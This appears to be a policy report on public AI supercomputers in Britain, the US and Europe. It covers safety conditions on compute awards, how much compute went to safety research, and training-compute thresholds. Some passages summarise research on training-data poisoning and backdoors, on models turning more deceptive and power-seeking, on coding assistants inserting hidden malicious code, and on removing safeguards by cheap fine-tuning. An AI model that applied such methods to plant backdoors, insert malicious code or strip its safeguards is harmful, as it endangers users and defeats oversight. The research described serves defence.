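None of these published rules requires a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The rules also don't require a safety plan for what a team will do if its model proves more capable than expected. An application form or a separate set of terms could include such requirements, but a programme that took them seriously would have good reason to mention them in the call, since applicants would need time and computing power to meet them.

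The AI Act indirectly provides the closest thing to a required evaluation. Bristol and the organisers of the Grand Challenge expect users to comply with the Act, so a developer that ignored its duty to evaluate the most capable models could lose its computing time as well as face a fine. Losing computing time is a useful extra penalty, but people mainly use these machines for research, most of which the Act doesn't cover.

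The rules usually encourage researchers to release their results. The NAIRR Pilot required in its first call that "all project results must be open and publishable". Bristol's users have to share their useful results with the public, and EuroHPC JU expects its users to report on their work and help to publicise it. These are good rules for most science, because taxpayers have paid for the work, other researchers can check it, and a university that uses the chips for free can't keep the findings to itself.

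A few results are dangerous to share, such as a reliable way to remove a model's safeguards. Neither the pilot nor the NAIRR Task Force offered an exception for research that could cause serious harm, though both offered exceptions for other reasons. In its first call, the pilot let researchers who expected to produce commercially valuable inventions make separate arrangements with the organisation supplying the computer. The Task Force would have excused small businesses and anyone working with protected data from its open-source rule.

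A careful team could publish a paper about its findings and keep the weights and the most harmful details private. Reviewers would be unlikely to object, and "publishable" leaves some room for judgement. But the team would be relying on the reviewers' good sense, and a less careful team could release everything and still meet the programme's requirements.

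## How much of the computing time went to safety work?

Safety researchers have used public machines in both Britain and the United States, and some of their findings are important. The amount of computing time they got is much harder to establish. DSIT guaranteed AISI a share of Britain's machines, but its Roadmap does not give the size of that share. American officials mostly describe their awards by giving examples. EuroHPC asks all applicants for ethical AI, which does not show how many of them study safety.

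### A year on Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI, Britain's largest AI machine, has 5,448 chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Running every chip for all 8,760 hours of a year would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours, so one per cent of the machine for a year is at most about 480,000 GPU-hours. Actual output is lower because machines need maintenance and chips sometimes wait for work.

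Around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users shared Isambard-AI in its first year. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes ten of the projects, two of them on AI security. The table lists those two and the five others for which Bristol gave enough detail to calculate their computing time.

| Project | GPU-hours | Share of a year's maximum |
|---|---|---|
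| Diagnosing dementia from blood tests (Prima Mente, a company) | 1,000,000 | 2.1 per cent |
| Language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish | Over 500,000 | Over 1 per cent |
| Recognising human actions in video | 180,000 | 0.4 per cent |
| Financial forecasting | 50,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| Mapping air pollution | About 400 | Under 0.001 per cent |
| How stories about AI shape a model's behaviour | Not given | Unknown |
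| How easily someone can poison a model's training data | Not given | Unknown |

The dementia project received about 2,600 times as much computing time as the pollution project used, so the number of projects on a subject is a very poor guide to its share of computing time. Two of Bristol's ten stories were about safety, but the share among all projects may differ, because Bristol presumably picked its stories for variety.

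### What AISI's share produced

Both safety projects involved AISI, and both needed a lot of chips because the researchers trained language models from scratch.

Geodesic Research, a group funded by philanthropists, worked with AISI to test whether models learn bad behaviour from stories about bad AI. The researchers wrote fake news stories and research articles, along with fiction, that showed AI as either dangerous or well behaved, and added them to their models' training data. Models trained on the stories about dangerous AI became more inclined to deceive and seek power, while the stories about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. These positive stories had a strong effect even when they made up only 0.1 per cent of the training data. Geodesic's models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the effect may not carry over fully. OpenAI has since used Geodesic's synthetic data in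 its own experiments.

In the other project, AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on backdoors, which are hidden faults that an attacker plants in a model and can set off later. The researchers found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one across a wide range of model sizes. Most people had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more, because they learn from more text. The finding is worrying because almost anyone can put 250 documents on the web.

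Both projects are closer to basic research than to the testing and risk analysis for which DSIT promised AISI computing time. They are also a good argument for giving a safety institute its own chips, because researchers who can only send questions to a finished model cannot control what it was trained on.

AISI gives some of its guaranteed computing time to researchers it selects from outside government. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), another Geodesic paper, states that the work was possible only because AISI granted access to Isambard-AI. The paper also acknowledges credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for the use of their models, which generated training text and graded the results. A single safety project can depend on a public machine, company donations and philanthropic money at once, but only the time on the public machine counts as public computing time.

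A grant from the AI Security Institute (AISI) is not evidence that a team used AIRR. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), for example, acknowledges a grant from AISI's Alignment Project but doesn't name a machine. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the project's first recipients and put total funding at £27 million. If all of it went to those 60 projects, they would get an average of £450,000 each. Spent only on H100 chips, at the £36,000 DSIT quotes for one, that would buy about a dozen. Running for a year, they would supply roughly 110,000 GPU-hours, or a ninth of what Prima Mente received.

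### The queue for Sovereign AI

Sovereign AI, AISI's partner in the guarantee, received about 200 requests from start-ups in three months. The requests totalled 67 million GPU-hours, an average of around 335,000 each. Meeting them all would take Isambard-AI about 17 months, even if nobody else used it.

This measures demand, and probably overstates it, since applicants have little reason to ask for less free computing time. It still shows how much demand competes with AISI's share. Sovereign AI announced that it was doubling its companies' compute but didn't disclose the original amount.

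Subtracting Sovereign AI's time from the total wouldn't give the safety share either, because that time wasn't purely commercial. *Design Space of Self-Consistent Electrostatic Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a paper on simulating how atoms interact, acknowledges Sovereign AI for time on Isambard-AI. Some of the start-ups that applied are building cybersecurity tools, and a few of those tools might count as safety work.

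The British government does publish totals for its open competitions. UKRI set aside 8 million GPU-hours for a call in its priority sciences and another 2 million for a call that included early-stage AI products. Together they equal about a fifth of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum, though some of the time was on Dawn. The government again left safety off its list of priority areas in a later call.

Officials should be able to produce a similar total for AISI. Slides by Alam (2025) show that the people who allocate AIRR's time have a dashboard that reports how projects use it. AISI has good reasons to keep some of its tests secret, but a yearly total would reveal very little about them, and it would let Parliament check whether the guarantee amounts to 1 per cent or 10 per cent of the machine's time.

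### Counting American awards

The American NAIRR Pilot publishes more about individual projects. Its public register includes information about each allocation, so anyone can count awards by subject, but the count for safety depends heavily on how safety is defined.

The pilot made its first 35 awards in May 2024, after its safety-themed first call. The U.S. Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) reports that 27 teams got time on NSF-funded systems and eight on the department's own. It mentions projects on the safety and security of language models, on privacy and on synthetic data, as well as on permafrost, aquatic sciences and farm pests, but gives no totals by subject.

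Under a strict rule, a project counts as safety work only if its main aim is to find, explain or prevent harmful behaviour by an AI system, including behaviour that an attacker causes. A wide rule also counts any project with a stated aim of making AI more private, fair or reliable. The table applies both rules to eight of the 35 projects, using descriptions from Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Projects Greenlighted in National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024), Vanderbilt University's *Novel approach to safeguard patient data included among NSF-led National AI Research* (2024), the University of Utah, Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* and UCSF (2024).

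| Host | Subject | Strict rule | Wide rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Teaching robots from human feedback | Borderline | Yes |
| Stanford | Monitoring intensive-care patients, with checks for bias | No | Yes |
| Vanderbilt | Safeguarding patient data | No | Yes |
| Utah | Testing whether compressed language models still work properly | No | Yes |
| Argonne | Trustworthy AI for science | Unclear | Yes |
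| Argonne | AI models that stand in for large simulations | No | No |
| Argonne | Tools for climate research | No | No |
| UCSF | A model trained on clinical notes | No | No |

Five of the eight projects count as safety work under the wide rule, and between none and two under the strict rule. Stanford's robot project shows why some work is hard to classify. It uses learning from human feedback, a standard way to make an AI system do what people want, and the team cares about robots behaving safely around people. But the same technique makes robots more useful, and the project's stated focus is on learning effective reward functions, which score how well a robot is doing.

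These eight projects are not a fair sample, because universities and laboratories chose to publicise them. The strict count for all 35 must be above zero, because the Department of Energy mentions work on language-model safety that isn't among the eight. Even so, it might be accurate to describe this round of awards both as mostly about trustworthy AI and as only slightly about dangerous AI.

Later awards are harder to classify because by September 2025 the NAIRR Pilot (2025) had a single focus area for methods that "enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust". A count by focus area would therefore group a tool for finding new materials with a study of deceptive models.

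### Hours, and who supplied them

Counting awards also leaves out their size. Utah's team got 20,000 hours on one machine. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* reports that the Nobel laureate David Baker got 5,000 hours on another for work on proteins. The machines differ in speed, so these hours aren't directly comparable.

CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, estimated how much computing the pilot's first government machines provided for AI projects. It found about 3.3 million allocated hours, some counted per chip and others per node, which can contain several chips. To compare them, it converted the hours it could assign to particular machines into 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming that the hardware ran at full speed. One H100 would need about 900,000 hours to do that much. On this estimate,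 which leaves out resources added after April 2024, the American pilot began with slightly less computing time than Britain later gave to one dementia company. Even a large share of it would have given safety projects little computing time.

The pilot has grown since. Slides in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) list more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) puts the total at about 900 research teams and educators after two and a half years. Government agencies supplied resources to 266 projects and companies to 172, and some projects received both.

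The committee that matches projects to machines includes representatives of every provider, so a company could learn, before the work starts, that a researcher plans to look for faults in its product. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask the pilot to hide their proposal from its non-government partners. This protection is sensible, but researchers who use it give up the companies' resources.

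Antypas's slides include a chart of allocations by scientific field, measured in equivalent hours on an A100 chip, so NSF could report hours for safety too if it added safety as a category. In its evaluation plan for the 2026 financial year, NSF proposed to study the pilot's lessons or early results in one priority area. The candidates included safe, secure and trustworthy AI and human health, so NSF could complete the evaluation without looking at safety.

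### What American safety projects produced

Two of the five projects featured in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* concern AI security or interpretability. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built MalInstructCoder to test AI coding assistants, and found that an attacker could make an assistant insert hidden malicious code into otherwise normal-looking software. This is a practical danger because AI now writes so much code. The other project, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, is a service that will let researchers examine the internal computations of large models. It may be the more valuable of the two because many teams can use it.

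Other safety work appears in the acknowledgements of papers. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which drew on two NAIRR awards, describes a method meant to keep a model's safety training working when someone disables parts of its network. A project at the University of Washington studied how to remove backdoors, and NYU Tandon described a project on getting models to follow safety rules when they interpret images and video, for uses such as self-driving cars.

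All three of these projects would pass the strict rule, as would MalInstructCoder. They show that safety researchers can win time in open competition without a reserved share. To judge whether a reserved share would help, one would also need to know how many safety researchers applied and failed.

### Europe's label covers everything

In Europe, the wide rule can't distinguish safety work from other work, because EuroHPC's legal test means that every project admitted to its AI machines counts as trustworthy by definition. *Access to supercomputers for AI and data-intensive applications*, from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, describes a EuroHPC call that aims to support both "ethical artificial intelligence" and data-intensive applications in general. "Ethical" there could cover a study of model deception or a company's customer-service chatbot.

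A strict count would need a list of approved projects that gives each one's main aim and computing hours. EuroHPC has given a clear total for at least one competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge. The Next Web (2024) reported in June that four winners would share €1 million and 8.8 million hours on the LUMI and Leonardo supercomputers over a year, an average of 2.2 million hours each. That is far more than any individual British or American award described here. The competition was for start-ups that wanted to train large models, which is consistent with EuroHPC's stated aim of making European AI more competitive.

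### When chips are the wrong measure

Even a perfect record of GPU-hours would undercount some safety work. A team testing whether a company's model will help with a cyberattack mainly needs permission to test it, perhaps with its safeguards switched off, and may need very few chips of its own. The NAIRR pilot partly allowed for this in its second round, which offered access to foundation models as well as computing time. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the partners whose contributions became available in that round. Antypas's slides list projects that got model access separately from those that got large or small amounts of GPU time.

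A large allocation can also go to safety work of little value. Geodesic's 0.1 per cent result would be just as useful if it had taken a tenth of the computing time. To show what it had done for safety, a programme would therefore have to publish each project's aim, computing hours, any model access and results. Britain's allocators and NSF already collect much of this information.

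## Are the machines large enough to train a dangerous model?

A team with sole use of Isambard-AI could train a model past the European Union's threshold for "systemic risk" in about 54 days. In practice no team gets the whole machine, and the largest published awards of computing time are several times too small to reach the threshold. A team with sole use of one of Europe's large gigafactories would be able to pass the EU's threshold in three days and California's higher one in a month.

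### Working out a training run

The computation in a training run is the product of four numbers:

$$C = N \times P \times u \times t$$

*C* is the run's total computation in FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *P* the peak operations per second of each chip, *u* the utilisation (the share of that peak the run achieves) and *t* the time in seconds. Utilisation is well below 100 per cent because chips wait for data and for each other. For a well-managed run, 40 per cent, the figure used earlier for Grok 4, is a reasonable assumption.

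*P* is the figure most likely to mislead, because Nvidia lists several speeds for the GH200, the chip in Isambard-AI. The chip does 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training, and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. With "sparsity", a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero, the 8-bit figure doubles to 3,958 trillion, but developers rarely train models in a way that allows this.

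Multiplying the last figure by 5,448 chips gives the 21 AI exaFLOPS that the British government advertises. For ordinary 16-bit training, the machine's peak is 5.4 exaFLOPS, a quarter as much. DSIT wrote that a billion people with calculators, each doing one sum a second, would need 665 years to match one second of AIRR's work, but at 16-bit speed the figure is about 170 years.

In a day, Isambard-AI can therefore do

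$$5448 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 86400 \approx 1.9 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

The machine would need 54 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about 18 months to reach 10²⁶. If utilisation fell to 30 per cent, reaching 10²⁵ would take 71 days. A skilled team that did most of the computation in 8-bit precision could cut the time by up to half. On the same assumptions as the 54-day estimate, a million GPU-hours would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

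An 18-month training run would make little sense. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. In nine months, the whole of Isambard-AI could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or close to 10²⁶ at 8-bit precision.

The site's power supply determined the size of Isambard-AI. According to *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), the university first proposed 3,000 chips. The government then asked for as many as the site's 5 megawatts could run, and the suppliers managed to fit in 5,448.

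The next table shows the same calculation for larger machines, assuming one user has all the chips. The JUPITER row also applies to the first phase of a gigafactory of either size.

| Machine | Size in H100 equivalents | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | About 5,400 | 54 days | 18 months |
| JUPITER (Germany) | About 24,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
| Medium gigafactory, second phase | 75,000 | 4 days | 39 days |
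| Large gigafactory, second phase | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| AIRR at 420 AI exaFLOPS, if it were one machine | About 106,000 | 3 days | 28 days |

The last row is an upper limit because DSIT plans to spread the 420 AI exaFLOPS over several machines and rented cloud time, with a mix of chips for training models and for running them.

A gigafactory will also need fewer physical chips than the table suggests. Each GPU in Nvidia's newer GB200 system does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit work as an H100, so around 40,000 of them would count as 100,000 H100s.

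### What the legal thresholds mean

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer then takes on the Act's duties for the most capable models. The EU kept this threshold when it amended the Act in 2026. California and South Korea set theirs at 10²⁶ FLOP.

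The EU's threshold is a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidelines, says a developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends. A public operator would be well placed to anticipate a run that will cross the threshold, because it approves the GPU-hours in advance.

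None of these numbers measures danger directly. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a weak model by the standards of late 2026, but by outside estimates it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass that threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

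Models above the higher threshold will also become common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects more than 200 above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. If a public machine can train a model above either threshold by those dates, many companies will already have done so.

### Next to the private data centres

Isambard-AI could repeat GPT-4's training run in just under four months. The original run took OpenAI 90 to 100 days, so Britain's best public machine in 2026 is slightly slower than the one that trained a leading model four years earlier.

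The largest private sites are much larger than the public machines. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already do 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, about 85 times as much as Isambard-AI and enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to be able to do more than twice as many by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated that November, ranks Colossus 2 as the world's largest. It estimates that Huawei's big site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, so that site, like European governments' machines, is a long way behind.

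At their full planned size, the seven European gigafactories together could complete about 29 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. That is slightly more than Lee's estimate for Microsoft's Atlanta site in December 2025, although Lee may have assumed a different utilisation. Lee expects another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to be able to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to repeat the training run for Grok 4, the largest that Epoch AI lists. A large gigafactory would need about five months, so the gigafactories are credible places to train frontier models, even though private sites will stay well ahead.

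### Better methods make small machines more capable

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many had taken far less. The models below that figure included some that had pushed the frontier forward, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet. The disclosure made it much harder to conclude, as the earlier evidence would allow, that Isambard-AI is too small to train a frontier model of 2026.

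Nine months of computing on Isambard-AI may be enough to train some models that were near the frontier in 2026. Training one would still be hard for a university. A company runs many experiments before its final training run, and it has data and engineers that a public programme doesn't supply with the chips.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for plans to base international agreements on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, had probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and guessed that new methods in 2026 had made each unit of training compute about three times as effective. If that guess is right, a model that used to need 10²⁶ FLOP would now need about a third of that, which would take Isambard-AI about six months instead of 18.

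AI companies have started to discuss limits based on results rather than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Better methods lower the loss even when compute stays the same, so loss would reflect progress that a FLOP count does not. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve science problems.

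### Fine-tuning, biology and running a finished model

A user who starts from an open-weight model needs very little computing time to change it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would then take

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{8} = 4.2 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}$$

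or about 30 GPU-hours. An award from AIRR's Gateway route, the one for modest requests, would pay for this more than 300 times. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards as well as teach it something useful, and a threshold for large training runs would not catch it.

The EU's guidelines deal with part of this problem. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a model counts as general-purpose from about 10²³ FLOP, and developers who compress or distil a larger model must include the compute used for the original. For other changes to someone else's model, Orrick describes a compute test for when the person making them takes on a provider's duties. Such a test will still miss a harmful change that takes 30 GPU-hours.

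Biology needs a lower threshold. Biden's revoked executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP for most models but 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, on the reasoning that a specialised model could help someone design something dangerous without being large. Isambard-AI could reach 10²³ FLOP in about 13 hours, using about 70,000 GPU-hours. The smallest award in AIRR's November 2025 call, which included medicine and engineering biology, was 200,000 GPU-hours. Most biological models at that scale are harmless and useful, so reviewers could learn almost nothing about the danger from a team's GPU-hours.

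A user may not need to train a model. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. It did this by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A public machine that can run such a model can support this kind of work, for attack or defence.

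### Which machines and awards would a threshold catch?

Almost every current user stays below the legal thresholds because the machines are shared. About 1,000 projects used Isambard-AI in its first year, and one of them would have needed 7 million GPU-hours, or 15 per cent of the machine's maximum for the year, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The next table converts the main awards and requests into FLOP, on the generous assumption that every chip is as fast as an H100.

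| Award or request | GPU-hours | Training compute | Share of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR Gateway, maximum | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.1 per cent |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane, maximum | 50,000 | 7 × 10²² | 0.7 per cent |
| Average request to Sovereign AI | 335,000 | 5 × 10²³ | 5 per cent |
| AIRR's November 2025 call, maximum | 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 14 per cent |
| Large AI Grand Challenge (EU), average winner | 2,200,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 31 per cent |

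The NAIRR pilot's users are even further from having enough computing power to train a dangerous model. CSET estimates that all the computing time the pilot's first government machines offered AI projects adds up to less than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The most likely exception is Europe's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which requires a model with 400 billion parameters. If the model uses every parameter for every token, its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about 4 trillion tokens, which is not much text for a modern model. The prize of up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year could be enough. That share of JUPITER alone would supply three-quarters of the computing time required, and EuroHPC has several other large machines.

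AISI and Sovereign AI are harder to assess because their shares are undisclosed. If either controls 15 per cent of Isambard-AI, it could give a single project enough time to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Teams can also combine awards with computing time they buy elsewhere. Article 51 counts a model's total training compute, so a public award of 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could take a company's model past 10²⁵ even though the award supplied only a seventh of the compute.

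The EU's own share of computing time at a large gigafactory would be enough to train a dangerous model. If the EU bought 17 per cent of the capacity and gave it all to one developer, that developer could use 10²⁵ FLOP of compute in training in 17 days and 10²⁶ in just under six months. The private consortium would control most of the rest and could train a larger model faster.

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore apply to the gigafactories, a JUPITER-sized machine if one team had a large share of its time, and rare awards of about 7 million GPU-hours or more. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 70 million GPU-hours, would apply to little except the gigafactories and a long run on most of JUPITER.

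## Should public computing time carry safety conditions?

Public computing time should probably carry safety conditions, but they should be narrow. The legal thresholds in Europe, California and South Korea would apply to almost nobody who uses a public machine today, so programmes have to write their own rules if they are to prevent dangerous work. Researchers and campaigners have proposed four approaches: stricter rules for bigger requests, access to finished models instead of chips, general conditions on openness and testing, and computing time reserved for people who evaluate AI. Britain has reserved some time for AISI, and the NAIRR pilot has offered access to models. Neither has tried stricter safety rules for bigger requests.

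### More computing time, more questions

Under tiered access, users who want more computing time must meet stricter safety requirements. Whittlestone and colleagues proposed it for AIRR in 2023, in the same response that criticised the British compute review. They wanted the largest users to demonstrate responsible use or let outsiders scrutinise their systems. The five authors worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, GovAI and OpenAI.

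Two of them, Heim and Anderljung, had already worked out some of the details for the American programme in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022). They argued that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models have more uses, good and bad. Compute is also easy to measure, whereas there is no agreed measure of data quality, and developers often can't predict how people will use a model.

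In the bottom tier they described, people with small requests would explain their project, sign a code of conduct and accept spot checks. In the top tier, people with large requests would follow the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, go through a longer review and agree how they would publish. They might also have to pass an outside audit, or give a few dozen researchers early access and pay them a bounty for any flaws they found.

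A recent British competition shows what this would involve. The *AI open access call* (2026) offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project on Isambard-AI, from a total of 8 million. Heim and Anderljung suggested setting the tiers as a fraction of the compute used in a leading model's final training run. If that model is Grok 4, a threshold of 1 per cent would be about 3.5 million GPU-hours, more than any project could request, so the top tier would have been empty. At 0.1 per cent, the threshold would be about 350,000 GPU-hours. The government could make at most 22 awards of that size from the total, which is a manageable number of extra reviews.

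The table applies the idea to three requests. The first and last rows follow Heim and Anderljung. The middle row is one way to fill the gap they left.

| Request | Before the award | During the project | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small: 50,000 GPU-hours (7 × 10²² FLOP) | Project description, code of conduct | Spot checks | Nothing extra |
| Medium: 500,000 GPU-hours (7 × 10²³ FLOP) | The same, plus two pages on possible harms, which a safety specialist reads | A duty to report unexpected dangerous abilities | A short test for any danger the specialist raised |
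| Very large: 7 million GPU-hours (10²⁵ FLOP) | Full review against the NIST framework, agreed publication plan | Outside audit or attempts to break the model's safeguards | Early access for a few dozen researchers, then a monitored service |

The thresholds would vary by field, because a leading protein-folding model needs much less compute than a leading language model. An engineering biology project might reach the medium tier at 70,000 GPU-hours, where it could pass the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models.

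In the actual call, every applicant got the same question about ethics and responsible research, whatever the size of the request. The call had three tiers, but they ranked proposals by merit, with a lottery to settle close cases. Applicants each reviewed up to five other proposals, and UKRI arranged the reviews so that nobody's scores could affect their own ranking. But a fusion physicist is poorly placed to judge whether a language model is dangerous, so a safety tier would need specialist reviewers as well.

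The strongest objection to tiered access is that compute is a poor guide to danger. A user can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model in about 30 GPU-hours, which would put the project at the bottom of the lowest tier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) concedes that fine-tuning can greatly increase what a model can do, but recommends counting only the main training run because regulators can't re-measure a model after every change. That is reasonable for a national law. A public operator could easily count fine-tuning too, since it already records every GPU-hour, but the number would be too small to indicate whether a project was dangerous.

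Tiers therefore need a second trigger, based on what the project does. Removing safeguards, training on the genomes of dangerous viruses or building tools for cyberattacks could each lead to a closer review, whatever the project's size. Heim and Anderljung suggested something similar, with stricter requirements in high-risk fields such as healthcare and biometric identification. A second trigger makes tiered access more complicated, but much more likely to catch the projects that need review.

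### Lending a model instead of a machine

Heim and Anderljung also recommended giving researchers access to existing models. The government would set up a platform with an API, which lets people use a model on someone else's computer without getting a copy of it. Researchers could use their computing allocation to query models, including those that companies hosted themselves. They could also use the platform to fine-tune models and study their internal workings.

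Studying an existing model can be far cheaper than training one. Heim and Anderljung estimated that a study of GPT-3's bias against Muslims probably needed less than $100 of compute, while Google's PaLM, a leading language model of 2022, cost between $9 million and $23 million to train. A researcher who wants to find faults in a leading model shouldn't have to build one first. Whittlestone and colleagues similarly thought that, for AIRR, access to companies' models would support scrutiny more directly than raw compute would.

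Structured access also gives the operator some control over misuse. The operator could watch for suspicious queries, such as requests for huge amounts of political text, and limit the riskiest models to approved applicants. Academics could share their own models through the platform without releasing the weights. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane had already argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that NAIRR should provide structured access alongside data and compute.

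The main weakness is that a company has to agree. Heim and Anderljung expected getting that agreement to be the hardest part, and suggested that companies might join to help their reputation, to get free help in finding flaws, or for payment. But a company that joins voluntarily can also restrict what researchers see, or leave. Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed how quickly researchers could lose access to a model they were studying.

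Model access is very useful alongside chips but a poor replacement for them, partly because some safety questions require training a model from scratch, as AISI's work on poisoned data did. Public machines can host open-weight models without anyone's permission, which solves part of the access problem, but these are usually not the models the public most needs outsiders to check.

Giving researchers cash would be simpler than giving them computing time. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, asked the British panel to consider cash, since researchers may know better than a central planner whether they need chips, staff or data. They also argued that providing compute directly avoids awkward university purchasing rules and lets a national buyer get better prices. Safety is another reason to provide it directly, since an operator can stop a program on its own machine.

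### Openness, testing and dangerous results

Davies and Vipra recommend that governments "explore" a wider set of conditions. Users might have to publish their findings and share the models they train, though they could still develop commercial products later. Governments could also require responsible practice and safety testing, and regulators and standards bodies could help write the rules. Davies and Vipra warn that strict requirements could deter valuable research. They also acknowledge that specific mechanisms are underdeveloped and that funders, universities and regulators hold many of the powers needed.

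Their caution is sensible, but it leaves an operator with little to put in a contract. The conditions can also conflict, which is a bigger problem. If a team must both test its model and share it, the test is useful only if it happens before sharing and the team is allowed to keep a dangerous model private.

Under ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a network of American research computers, allocations are for "open research intended for publication", much as on NAIRR and Isambard-AI. Heim and Anderljung cite a case that fits such a rule badly, in which scientists had an AI system for finding medicines look for toxic molecules instead. It proposed several new ones that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. The public benefits from learning that this is possible, but not from getting a copy of the model.

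The remedy is a narrow exception that the operator has to approve. It could let a team withhold the weights, or offer the model through an API that blocks the most toxic results. The operator should decide because start-ups have an obvious motive to claim that their most valuable results are too dangerous to share.

### Computing time for evaluators

The fourth proposal puts no duty on ordinary users. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024), written for a Spanish-speaking organisation that studies catastrophic risks, argued that EuroHPC's machines were unlikely to help European companies train frontier models. Bas and Acelas wanted the EU to use them for work that leading companies neglect, including safety research. One of their recommendations was to give the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, a computing budget to spend as it saw fit. The Office would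 use some for its own projects and pass most of it, along with credits for querying companies' models, to academics and independent evaluators.

Bas and Acelas built on a remark by Ursula von der Leyen, who had said at Bletchley that independent scientists who evaluate AI would need public funding and "access to the best supercomputers". EuroHPC's rules in 2024 made such access difficult. The smallest request it accepted for an AI project was 7,000 hours on a computer with four GPUs, or 28,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning Alpaca, a well-known academic model, had taken 24 GPU-hours. A full research project needs many such runs, but seldom the thousand or more that the minimum request would cover. Users could also use only 10 per cent of their allocation to run finished models, which is much of what an evaluator does. EuroHPC has since opened quick routes for small requests from companies, so the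 complaint about the minimum request is partly out of date.

Reserving time for evaluators would take up little of a public machine's capacity. One per cent of Isambard-AI for a year would cover about 20,000 runs the size of Alpaca's, even without allowing for Isambard-AI's faster chips. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, already runs a cluster for safety researchers, which Bas and Acelas credit with enabling over a hundred papers. Bas and Acelas also suggested a secure site where outsiders could examine a frontier model's weights, but this would be far more expensive because it would need physical isolation and a team able to resist determined hackers.

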